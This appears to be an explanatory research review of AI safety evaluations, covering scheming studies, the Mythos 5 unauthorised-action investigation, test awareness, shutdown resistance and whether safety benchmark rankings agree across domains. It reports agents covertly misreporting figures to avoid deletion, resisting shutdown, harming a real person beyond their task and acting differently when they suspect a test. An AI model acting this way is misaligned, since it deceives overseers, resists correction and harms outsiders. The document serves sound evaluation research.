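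Scheming means pursuing an unwanted goal covertly while appearing to cooperate. *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, March 2026) tested several agents in four realistic scenarios. Each gave the agent an opportunity to covertly protect itself, gain resources or preserve its goals. The only agent that schemed was Gemini 3 Pro, in 3% of runs of one scenario, where it could misreport figures to avoid being deleted.

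The researchers then added passages encouraging initiative and persistence to the system prompt, some from earlier scheming tests and some from real products. Most of the passages from products had little effect, but one from Comet, an AI web browser, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%. They used Gemini 3 Pro with the Comet passage to study other changes.

| Set-up for Gemini 3 Pro | Runs with scheming |
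|---|---|
| Ordinary system prompt | 3% |
| With a passage designed to encourage scheming-related traits | 91% |
| With the passage from Comet | 59% |
| Comet passage, file-editing tool removed | 7% |
| Comet passage, all tools removed | 63% |
| Comet passage, no threat of deletion | 3% |
| Comet passage, agent's analysis no longer decisive | 7% |

Hopman and colleagues infer that a robust underlying goal isn't driving the behaviour, and the tool results support them. If removing the file editor lowered the scheming rate by taking away the means to scheme, removing every tool should have lowered it too, but it didn't. In log-odds, the fall from 59% to 7% is about twice as large as the effect of changing the company's name in the insider-trading scenario. Models also differed in how they reacted to having tools, which made Gemini 3 Pro scheme more but made Grok 4 and a smaller Gemini model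 scheme less.

A stable goal also does not easily explain the effect of oversight. An agent that schemed sensibly would be more careful if the user planned to check the spreadsheet later, yet mentioning the check sometimes raised the rate of misbehavior. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the reminder seems to have drawn their attention to the chance to edit the file beforehand.

A stable tendency can still depend on circumstances, though. A person who steals only when short of money has a tendency to steal under those conditions. Gemini 3 Pro schemed mainly when it faced deletion and could influence the decision, as one would expect if it had a goal of protecting itself. But the threat of deletion might instead have triggered scheming by making the prompt resemble stories about AI systems that fight for survival. Results from one model in one scenario can't show which explanation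 is right. The researchers also chose the Comet combination because its rate was high, so most changes to it were likely to lower the rate.

If an agent never schemes in 100 runs, its true rate in that configuration is probably below 4%. This limit doesn't apply to the same agent with a different system prompt or one fewer tool, because none of the runs used those settings, and more runs in the original configuration wouldn't change that. Suppose the agent schemes often in one in twenty of the configurations customers use. Testers who try ten configurations at random have a 60% chance of missing all of these, and they would need to try 59 to reduce that chance to 5%.

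### Why SchemeArena found much higher rates

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios rather than four and turned four factors on or off: a stated long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of replacement, hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring. Five agents, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, schemed in 22% to 32% of runs with every factor off. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points. With a long-term goal, the reported rates were 74% to 81%.

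The baseline seems to contradict the near-zero rates that Hopman and colleagues found, but much of the difference could come from how the studies chose scenarios and scored runs. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a goal and a hint. This suits a stress test, but the resulting baseline doesn't describe ordinary tasks. They also counted runs in which the agent only reasoned about scheming, while Hopman and colleagues required a covert action. SchemeArena also tested older agents.

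The judge may also have inflated the baseline. On a human-labelled sample, it caught every case of scheming, and its accuracy and precision (the share of flagged runs that were really scheming) were both 83.03%. With no missed cases, these figures can match only if the judge cleared none of the honest runs. The check therefore gives no reason to trust the judge on honest runs, which matter most when scheming is rare. If it wrongly flagged one honest run in five, a measured baseline of 22% to 32% would correspond to a true rate of about 2% to 15%. A second judge, GPT-5, had the same problem, with accuracy and precision both at 84.9%.

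Those errors are too small to explain the jump when Ruan and colleagues added a goal. But in their published example, the system prompt tells the agent to make sure it stays deployed. An agent that then does so covertly is partly following instructions, as the models with the gold rings were. The jump is therefore good evidence that agents will pursue a harmful goal their operator gives them, but much weaker evidence that they have such a goal without being given one.

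Telling agents that someone was monitoring their actions didn't deter them in SchemeArena either. Misbehavior rates for o4-mini, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each rose by about five percentage points, though each rise on its own could be due to chance.

Testing many scenarios could in principle show whether a tendency to scheme is stable, but average rates can't, because a minority of the 400 scenarios could account for most of the scheming. Testers would need to run each scenario several times and publish the results for each one.

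### When new facts don't change the behaviour

The studies so far mostly found that small changes had large effects. The UK AI Security Institute found the reverse when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against a real person during a cybersecurity test. In its reasoning, the model had treated this person as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the person was not part of the exercise.

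Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers recreated the summary from just before the decisive step and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, using a simulator in place of the internet. In a separate condition, they asked the model directly about the target and the limits of its task.

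With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 statements. Only adding an explicit ban to the 16 statements made a clear difference. With the ban, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The added facts should change the model's decision, so making the same decision anyway is a fault, like ignoring the patient's kidney disease. The results also show why testers shouldn't rely on asking a model what it would do. Of the six other models in the comparison, all but Opus 5.5 often went ahead even though they said, when asked, that it would cause harm. For some of these five, the gap between their answers and their actions was less clear when the researchers asked only whether the person was real.

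Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, probably to complete its task. When asked about the target, it often gave invalid reasons, all of which supported the conclusion that this person was simulated. If it were simply confused, some of its mistakes should have suggested that the person was real.

The agents may also have been carrying on with what they seemed to have started, because each run began with a summary in which the agent was already committed to a plan. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an investigation of motives behind model misbehaviour, traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up for it.

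A second experiment reduces this problem. The researchers generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the agent started with a record of failed attempts but no plan to act against an outsider. Mythos 5 went as far as the final unauthorised step in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 had often gone ahead in the replay, so starting with a plan may have mattered a good deal for them, but it can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

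Agents with the same misbehavior rate can also have different tendencies. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but when GPT-5.5 stopped, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the action was harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 therefore seems more likely to misbehave if the obstacles disappear. Mythos 5 also mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 60% rate may underestimate how often it would misbehave with easier targets.

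### How awareness of being tested can look like a wording effect

Changing the prompt is the most effective way to test an explanation of a model's behaviour, according to *Why Did My Model Do That?*, but it can be hard to know what the change altered. For example, it can alter whether the model thinks it is being tested.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 40% of runs when it believes a scenario is real and in 5% when it suspects it is being tested (invented figures). It suspects a test in 20% of runs with one wording and in 80% with another.

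| Wording | Suspects a test | Overall rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of runs | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33% |
| Second | 80% of runs | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% |

The testers would report that rewording changed the rate by 21 points, but the wording affects what the agent does only by changing whether it believes the scenario is real. The second wording would look safer in the test but give little protection in real use, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test.

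The same problem affects comparisons between models. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs of the 100 challenges. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how far the newer models' lower rates reflect better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and may have acted more freely than it would with real people at stake.

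Suspicion might also increase misbehaviour if the model treats the obstacle as a puzzle. In Google DeepMind's shutdown scenario, Gemini disobeyed the instruction to allow a shutdown in some runs, and in 89% of those it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This fits the puzzle explanation, but Google DeepMind doesn't give the figure for the runs in which Gemini obeyed. If the suspicion was just as common in those runs, it wouldn't explain why Gemini disobeyed in the others.

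Awareness of being tested doesn't always change how models behave. In a small 2026 project based on earlier scheming tests, models mentioned being evaluated in 60% to 87% of runs when a memo said that someone would review their actions. With an ordinary workplace note instead, they did so in 0% to 40% of runs, though with only ten runs per model. The models behaved about the same whether the memo said they were being evaluated or were in real use. Awareness also probably doesn't explain Hopman and colleagues' near-zero rates, since Gemini 3 Pro mentioned a test in at most 2% of runs and the other models never did.

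Testers can separate the runs where the model mentions a test from those where it doesn't, then compare the wordings within each group. In the invented example, the difference between wordings would disappear within each group. Real data will be less clear, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. A better remedy is to make the test hard to distinguish from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in runs that the models could not reliably tell from deployment, and found no confirmed sabotage.

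### What a stable tendency would look like

If an agent has a stable tendency to misbehave, its rate of misbehavior should change when something relevant to the tendency changes and stay about the same otherwise. Different explanations of shutdown resistance therefore predict different results.

| Change to the scenario | The model protects itself | The model finishes assigned tasks | The model reacts to incidental cues |
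|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Complies | No consistent pattern |
| Shutdown now means permanent deletion | Resists more | About the same | No consistent pattern |
| A tool that isn't needed for resisting is removed | About the same | About the same | May change a lot |

Gemini 2.5 Pro complied after finishing the maths, which fits the second explanation. The results for Gemini 3 Pro with the Comet passage are mixed. The threat of deletion mattered, as the first explanation predicts, but so did a tool that apparently wasn't needed. Palisade found that models resisted more when told that they would never run again. This also fits the first explanation, although the models may have treated such an unlikely story as fiction.

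To rule out accidental causes, testers should make each change in several scenarios written by different people. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* warns that conflicting instructions and unintended nudges can easily produce behaviour that looks interesting but comes from the set-up. Testers should also record open objections separately from inaction. In the small project with the memo, a program that counted only covert actions recorded Claude Opus 4.6 acting against a harmful replacement system in 12% of runs. But the model responded in all 60 runs, mostly by objecting openly in its report, so its tendency to respond was very stable.

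If the tendency belongs to the model, models should also rank in roughly the same order across scenarios and configurations. This would require differences between models to be large compared with the model × scenario and model × configuration terms in the formula for G. Hopman and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since removing tools lowered some models' misbehavior rates and raised others'.

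Mythos 5 comes closest to showing a stable tendency. It took the unauthorised step in most runs across 100 challenges, far more often than its successors, while rarely mentioning a test of its alignment. In the replay, it went ahead despite facts that should have stopped it. It seems to complete tasks by any available means unless someone forbids the particular step, and even a ban didn't always stop it. But all 100 challenges came from one automated pipeline and concerned cybersecurity, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to other situations.

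The most convincing evidence of a stable tendency would be successful prediction. Researchers could use half of their scenarios to work out when a model misbehaves, then publish predicted rates for the other half before running them. The predictions should cover some scenarios where the model is expected to behave well, such as being shut down after it has finished its work. Otherwise, if researchers had chosen their scenarios for high rates of misbehaviour, an explanation that predicts misbehaviour everywhere could do well.

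## Is a model that is safer in one domain also safer in others?

Suppose the hospital compares ten chatbots and picks the one with the lowest unsafe rate on medical questions. Later, it needs a chatbot for questions about debt. Whether the same model is still likely to be the best of the ten depends on whether the models keep roughly the same order, even if their unsafe rates change. If all ten do worse on debt but stay in the same order, the hospital's choice is still the right one. If all ten do better on debt but in a completely different order, the medical results didn't help it choose.

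Researchers have studied this by running many models on many benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Some pairs of safety benchmarks rank models almost identically, and others rank them in nearly the opposite order.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For each model, researchers take the difference d between its two ranks. With n models and no ties,

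ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For example, five models might rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on medicine and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on debt. Four of the ranks differ by one place, so the sum of d² is 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Some studies instead use Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves and so gives more weight to models far from the average.

A buyer may find it easier to think about pairs of models. If one model is safer than another in the first domain, how likely is it to be safer in the second? For scores that roughly follow a bell curve, the answers are:

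| Correlation | Chance that the safer model is also safer in the other domain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

So a correlation of 0.5, which sounds respectable, gives the hospital only two-to-one odds of having chosen the better of two models.

### Item response theory and factor analysis

A plain pass rate treats every request as equally informative. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, instead estimates how each request behaves. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes (usually by responding safely) is

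P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability. The request's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes half the time, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. For example, if a request has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, models with abilities of 0 and 2 pass it 27% and 73% of the time. If its discrimination is 3 instead, they pass 5% and 95% of the time, so the request separates the two models much better.

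The technical term "ability" can mislead, because a model that refused everything would have the highest ability on a test made up only of harmful requests.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits, called factors, that would produce the correlations between whole tests. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are related. If two tests load 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and have nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. When one factor reproduces all the correlations fairly well, a single ranking of the models is a reasonable summary. But a factor is only a pattern in how models differ from one another. It may not correspond to anything inside a model, and researchers have to name it themselves.

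### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They collected responses from 192 chat models, from very small ones to some with about a trillion parameters. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

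One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows the three factors, as named by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and (in reverse) OR-Bench-Hard | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity to reference answers, or a classifier |
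| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for stock phrases |

Models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, have a Pearson correlation of 0.89, so a model that is safer on one is very likely to be safer on the other. But both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may therefore come largely from differences in the models' general readiness to refuse (their criterion), and less from differences in how well they recognize harm.

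*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no relation between the two kinds of error in its 21 models. The larger study, which found an inverse relation, is probably the better guide to models in general. A separate study of 53 models, described below, found the same inverse relation with several other tests.

Refusal strictness was moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65) but almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01). Scores on AHB and TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.56, so models that looked safer on harmful requests tended to be less truthful.

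Some of the groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet it is grouped with a test of truthfulness. AdvBench also tests refusal, but it is grouped with a health benchmark instead of with HarmBench. Scoring methods may be the reason. As the last column of the table shows, the benchmarks in each group are scored in similar ways, and no scoring method appears in more than one group. The two tests that search for stock phrases, for example, would miss the same polite refusals. The three factors may therefore partly reflect three ways of scoring rather than three real traits, and the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which.

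The number of factors is also uncertain. Two of the three are based on only two benchmarks each, and the statistical criteria disagree about whether a third factor is needed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" factors a robust conclusion. Two factors are enough to rule out a single safety ranking for these eight benchmarks.

If testers average HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the third score partly cancels the other two, which makes the average hard to interpret. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score gives a much more coherent total, which 25 well-chosen items can reproduce with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary average. But the reversed score rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so the new total measures strictness well but is a poor measure of what a hospital wants.

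### How few requests are enough?

If many requests measure the same trait, most of them are redundant. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used three quarters of the models to choose 25 items for each factor, then checked how well these short tests ranked the remaining models.

| Factor | Rank correlation with the full result, chosen items | Same, 25 random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
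| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The three tests together use less than 2% of the items. But for refusal strictness and contextual harm, 25 random items did nearly as well, so the tests can be this short mostly because the items are redundant, not because they were cleverly selected.

Adaptive tests can be shorter still. They pick each new item to give the most information at the current estimate of the model's ability. An item's information is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's estimated chance of passing it. This is largest for items with high discrimination that the model has about an even chance of passing. Around ten items chosen this way reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard at 0.92 to 0.94.

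Short tests suit a developer who wants to check a model every week during training. They are riskier where wording matters, because the effects of rewording cancel out less over 25 requests than over hundreds. The random shifts in the earlier example moved the average over 370 requests by about 1.6 points, but they would move the average over 25 by about 6. A short test also has the same limits as the long one. It can reproduce a model's rank on HarmBench with fewer requests, but it adds no evidence that HarmBench predicts anything else.

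### Do HarmBench's own domains agree?

The correlation of 0.89 is between whole benchmarks, each of which mixes many domains. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) came closer to the hospital's question in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* by looking within a single benchmark, HarmBench. They used public results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard.

Stewart and colleagues had hoped to study four sets of harmful requests. In three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so the models differed too little to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, partly because the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both judge models gave it a perfect score.

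They then hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them from the rest. The best version with a single ability for each model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%. A version with three abilities, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, gave it about 77%. Using a separate ability for each of HarmBench's seven harm domains was no better than using three in any practical sense. (These percentages are conversions of the log-loss, the study's measure of prediction error.)

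Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Most of the other domains, such as cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and misinformation, correlated with one another at about 0.65 to 0.85, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.34 to 0.64. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, and less on its tendency to refuse. A judge's instructions also affected the unsafe rate far more for copyright than for any other category, so inconsistent scoring may contribute. After they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%.

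Outside copyright, if one model is safer than another in one domain, it has roughly a 73% to 82% chance of also being safer in a second. A buyer comparing published domain scores, each based on 22 to 67 requests, would see slightly less agreement, because these percentages come from correlations between estimated abilities, which have some of the noise removed.

A ranking by overall score can also hide differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI models with Anthropic models of the same overall ability and found 13 items on which the two groups differed. When they matched the models separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests, only one such item remained. This could happen if one company's models are stricter about copyright and the other's about something else. The groups contained only 21 and 11 models, though, and Stewart and colleagues don't rule out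 real differences within domains.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) seems to contradict the audit, but the two studies may describe similar models and differ mostly in how much leftover variation they take to justify a second dimension. The paper found a single dimension in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, and concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. Its main evidence is that the first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second. However, the first factor can dominate even when domains agree only moderately. If six domains all correlated at 0.75, the first factor would be 19 times as large as the second, yet a buyer who used one domain to choose between two models would pick the one that is less safe in another domain nearly a quarter of the time. Agreement between rankings also can't show that a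 model has one internal mechanism for refusal, because developers who train hard against one kind of harm may simply train hard against the others too.

### Benchmarks that share a label

The agreement is much weaker outside sets of harmful requests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median, and four on which scores depended more on the answer's format than its content. They labeled each of the remaining 48 by what its creators said it measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias.

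Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in similar ways, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Among the tests of refusal, of bias, and of safety detection (classifying content as safe or unsafe), correlations varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues found the same patterns when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

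They also predicted hidden responses on pairs of benchmarks, once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each. For pairs that shared a label, separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.012 on capability benchmarks and 0.032 on safety benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest gain was 0.062, for pairs of refusal and over-refusal tests, on which models tend to rank in opposite orders.

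In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a score format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a label did. Correlations were 0.275 higher between benchmarks with the same format (multiple choice, free text with an exact answer, or free text with a model as judge), compared with 0.138 higher between those with the same label.

That comparison is weaker evidence about safety tests than it looks. All of its judge-scored benchmarks test refusal, and all but one of its refusal benchmarks are judge-scored, so the effect of scoring is hard to separate from the effect of subject. The reasoning and comprehension tests also tend to agree with each other, which supports format as the explanation because they have different labels but similar scoring. The one exception among the refusal benchmarks is more informative, because it uses multiple-choice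 questions and ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. It is only one benchmark, but the result fits Gringras's finding that changing the answer format of the same questions can change how models rank.

Bias tests give further evidence that test design matters. Desai and colleagues found that a model's rank depended more on which test they used than on which group the test was about. Two different tests of gender bias agreed less than one test's results for gender and race, the opposite of what we would expect if gender bias were a single trait.

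### Agreement that comes from capability

Two safety tests can also agree because both measure something other than safety, such as general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues raised this possibility in *Safetywashing* (2024), two years before the other studies. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They weighted the benchmarks to make the combined scores differ as much as possible between models, and these scores captured about 71% of the variance in the benchmark results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer.

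| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| BBQ, where the passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, where the passage doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. A developer could report safety progress on those benchmarks just by training a larger model. Capability can also create a misleading correlation between domains. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability at about 0.82 and 0.81, so they would correlate with each other at about 0.66 (0.82 × 0.81) even if they had nothing else in common. A hospital might mistake that for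 evidence that a morally informed model is also honest. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

Later work by Desai and colleagues supports part of this. They found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. They also confirmed that accuracy on BBQ, which developers usually report as evidence about bias, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests.

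Whether more capable models do better or worse on a given type of safety test seems less fixed than the 2024 results suggested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of +0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks in 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 in an expanded set of 41, whereas Ren and colleagues had found negative values. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 in 21 models and −0.16 in 40. Neither difference between Wang and colleagues' smaller and larger sets is statistically clear, and their jailbreak test differed from the earlier ones. Still, there is little reason to treat the correlation as permanent for any type of test, because it also depends on which models developers have trained most thoroughly to refuse, and that can change within a year.

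### Agents that are safe in different ways

Wang and colleagues, who mainly studied AI agents, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. InjecAgent measures whether an agent follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Only five models completed the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, and five are too few to compare rankings.

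| Pair | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 |

In a wider analysis that added two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, the median correlation was only 0.22. A standard comparison with factors from random data showed no factors worth keeping. Wang and colleagues therefore don't infer a common safety factor. They couldn't have ruled one out either, because with 18 models, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to +0.5.

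Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst score on the R-Judge measure, because it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tries it and fails, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks. If the model became more capable, it could look less safe without being more willing to do harm.

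Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are tested. In the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing danger and refusing to cause it. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

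Even on a single benchmark, the ranking of models depends on the measure. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models, though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

One pair of tests did agree. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks. The uncertainty range is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, but the result makes sense because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. They agreed even though AgentHarm uses agents carrying out tasks with tools and the other test uses chatbots answering questions.

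*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found that four agent-safety benchmarks ranked models differently, and it attributes the differences partly to how the benchmarks were designed. Of the 40 benchmarks it classified, 24 measure only safety, and only four combine safety with usefulness in one score or test for needless refusals. A very cautious agent would do well on most agent-safety benchmarks, so two of them could rank models similarly because both reward caution.

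### Three reasons for a low correlation

Correlations between safety tests seem to be high when the tests measure the same behaviour in similar ways, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do. They are low when one test measures refusal and another measures something like recognizing danger in a record, and negative when one test rewards what another penalizes. Desai and colleagues used labels broad enough to group quite different tasks together, so the weak correlations they found don't contradict the strong ones. But measuring different behaviours is only one of three things that can make a correlation low.

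Poor measurement is another. If each test is noisy, the observed correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Reliability is the equivalent of G for a single test. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. Wang and colleagues measured reliability by splitting each of the three main agent benchmarks in half and comparing the halves. The reliabilities were 0.96 or higher, so a lucky or unlucky choice of items can't explain why the benchmarks disagreed. But the two halves share the same judge, style of wording and run, so errors from those sources would make the halves agree. Gringras's estimate of 0.25 suggests that reliability across different tests and set-ups can be far lower.

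The third reason is that the models hardly differ. The invented figures below are for two safety tests of 200 requests each, one per domain, with a true correlation of 0.8 between the domains.

| | Leading models only | Models of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe rate | 5% | 30% |
| Standard deviation of the models' true rates | 1 point | 15 points |
| Standard error of each measured rate | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
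| Reliability | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Observed correlation | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The relationship between the domains is the same in both columns, but researchers who tested only leading models might report that safety in one domain is a poor predictor of safety in the other. This is a good reason to drop saturated benchmarks before comparing rankings, as Desai et al. and Stewart et al. did.

Testers can partly distinguish the three reasons for a low correlation. If the cause is noise or a lack of variation, the correlation should rise when they add requests, use harder ones or include a wider range of models. If it stays low with reliable tests and varied models, the tests measure different things. The difference could be in the traits or in the scoring methods, and testers would have to measure each behaviour in more than one format to find out which. Psychologists have used this kind of crossed design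 since the 1950s, but existing safety benchmarks rarely allow it because their creators each chose one format for one behaviour.

The most relevant figures for the hospital are probably the correlations of about 0.65 to 0.85 between HarmBench's non-copyright domains, but these may be too high for its purposes for two reasons. First, they concern refusing harmful requests, whereas a debt service mostly needs to give sound advice to people who mean no harm. Second, they come from 81 models of very different quality, whereas the hospital will have a shortlist of good ones. If the correlation between two domains is 0.75 across all models, and the shortlisted models vary only a third as much in the first domain, the correlation within the shortlist would be about 0.35, even with perfect measurement. The chance that the safer of two models in the first domain is also safer in the second would fall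 from 77% to about 62%.

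## Does a model's pattern of weaknesses carry over to untested domains?

Once the hospital has chosen its chatbot, what makes it fail matters more than how it ranks against others. Suppose the medical tests showed that it gives its worst answers when patients say they have no time to see a doctor. Before testing any questions about debt, the hospital would like to know whether people with a bill due that afternoon will also get worse answers.

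A model's pattern of weaknesses carries over if the pressures that raise its unsafe rate most in one domain also raise it most in others, or if the model responds similarly to a particular cue across domains. In the invented figures below, only model C's pattern carries over.

| Pressure in the prompt | Model C, medicine | Model C, debt | Model D, medicine | Model D, debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight deadline | 20% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
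| Angry user | 10% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Order from a superior | 5% | 15% | 5% | 25% |

The medical results don't distinguish model C from model D. Model C is less safe on debt under every pressure, but deadlines are still its main weakness, so the hospital could prepare for them. If the hospital had model D, it would prepare for the wrong pressure.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that models that scored high in one category, such as honesty, tended to score high in the others. These rankings don't settle whether a model's pattern of weaknesses carries over, because models could keep the same order even if each model's weak spot changed from one category to the next.

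### Forbidden tools in four dangerous domains

*PropensityBench*, published in November 2025, comes closest to directly testing whether a model's pattern of weaknesses carries over. It ran 12 models as agents in simulated workplaces, using 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission). In each scenario, the model can achieve the same end with a safe tool or a harmful one. The system prompt forbids the harmful tool and describes the damage it would do.

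The safe tool always returns an error, with a message that the agent did nothing wrong. Only the harmful tool can finish the task. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages and has up to 12 turns to act after each. A run counts as unsafe if the agent uses the harmful tool at any point.

Each scenario has six versions, making 5,874 test cases in total. Each version applies a different kind of pressure: lack of time, financial loss, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power, or fading oversight. The average unsafe rate was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end of the run. Some of that rise could come from having more turns in which to fail, because the 18.6% covers only the first stage of each run.

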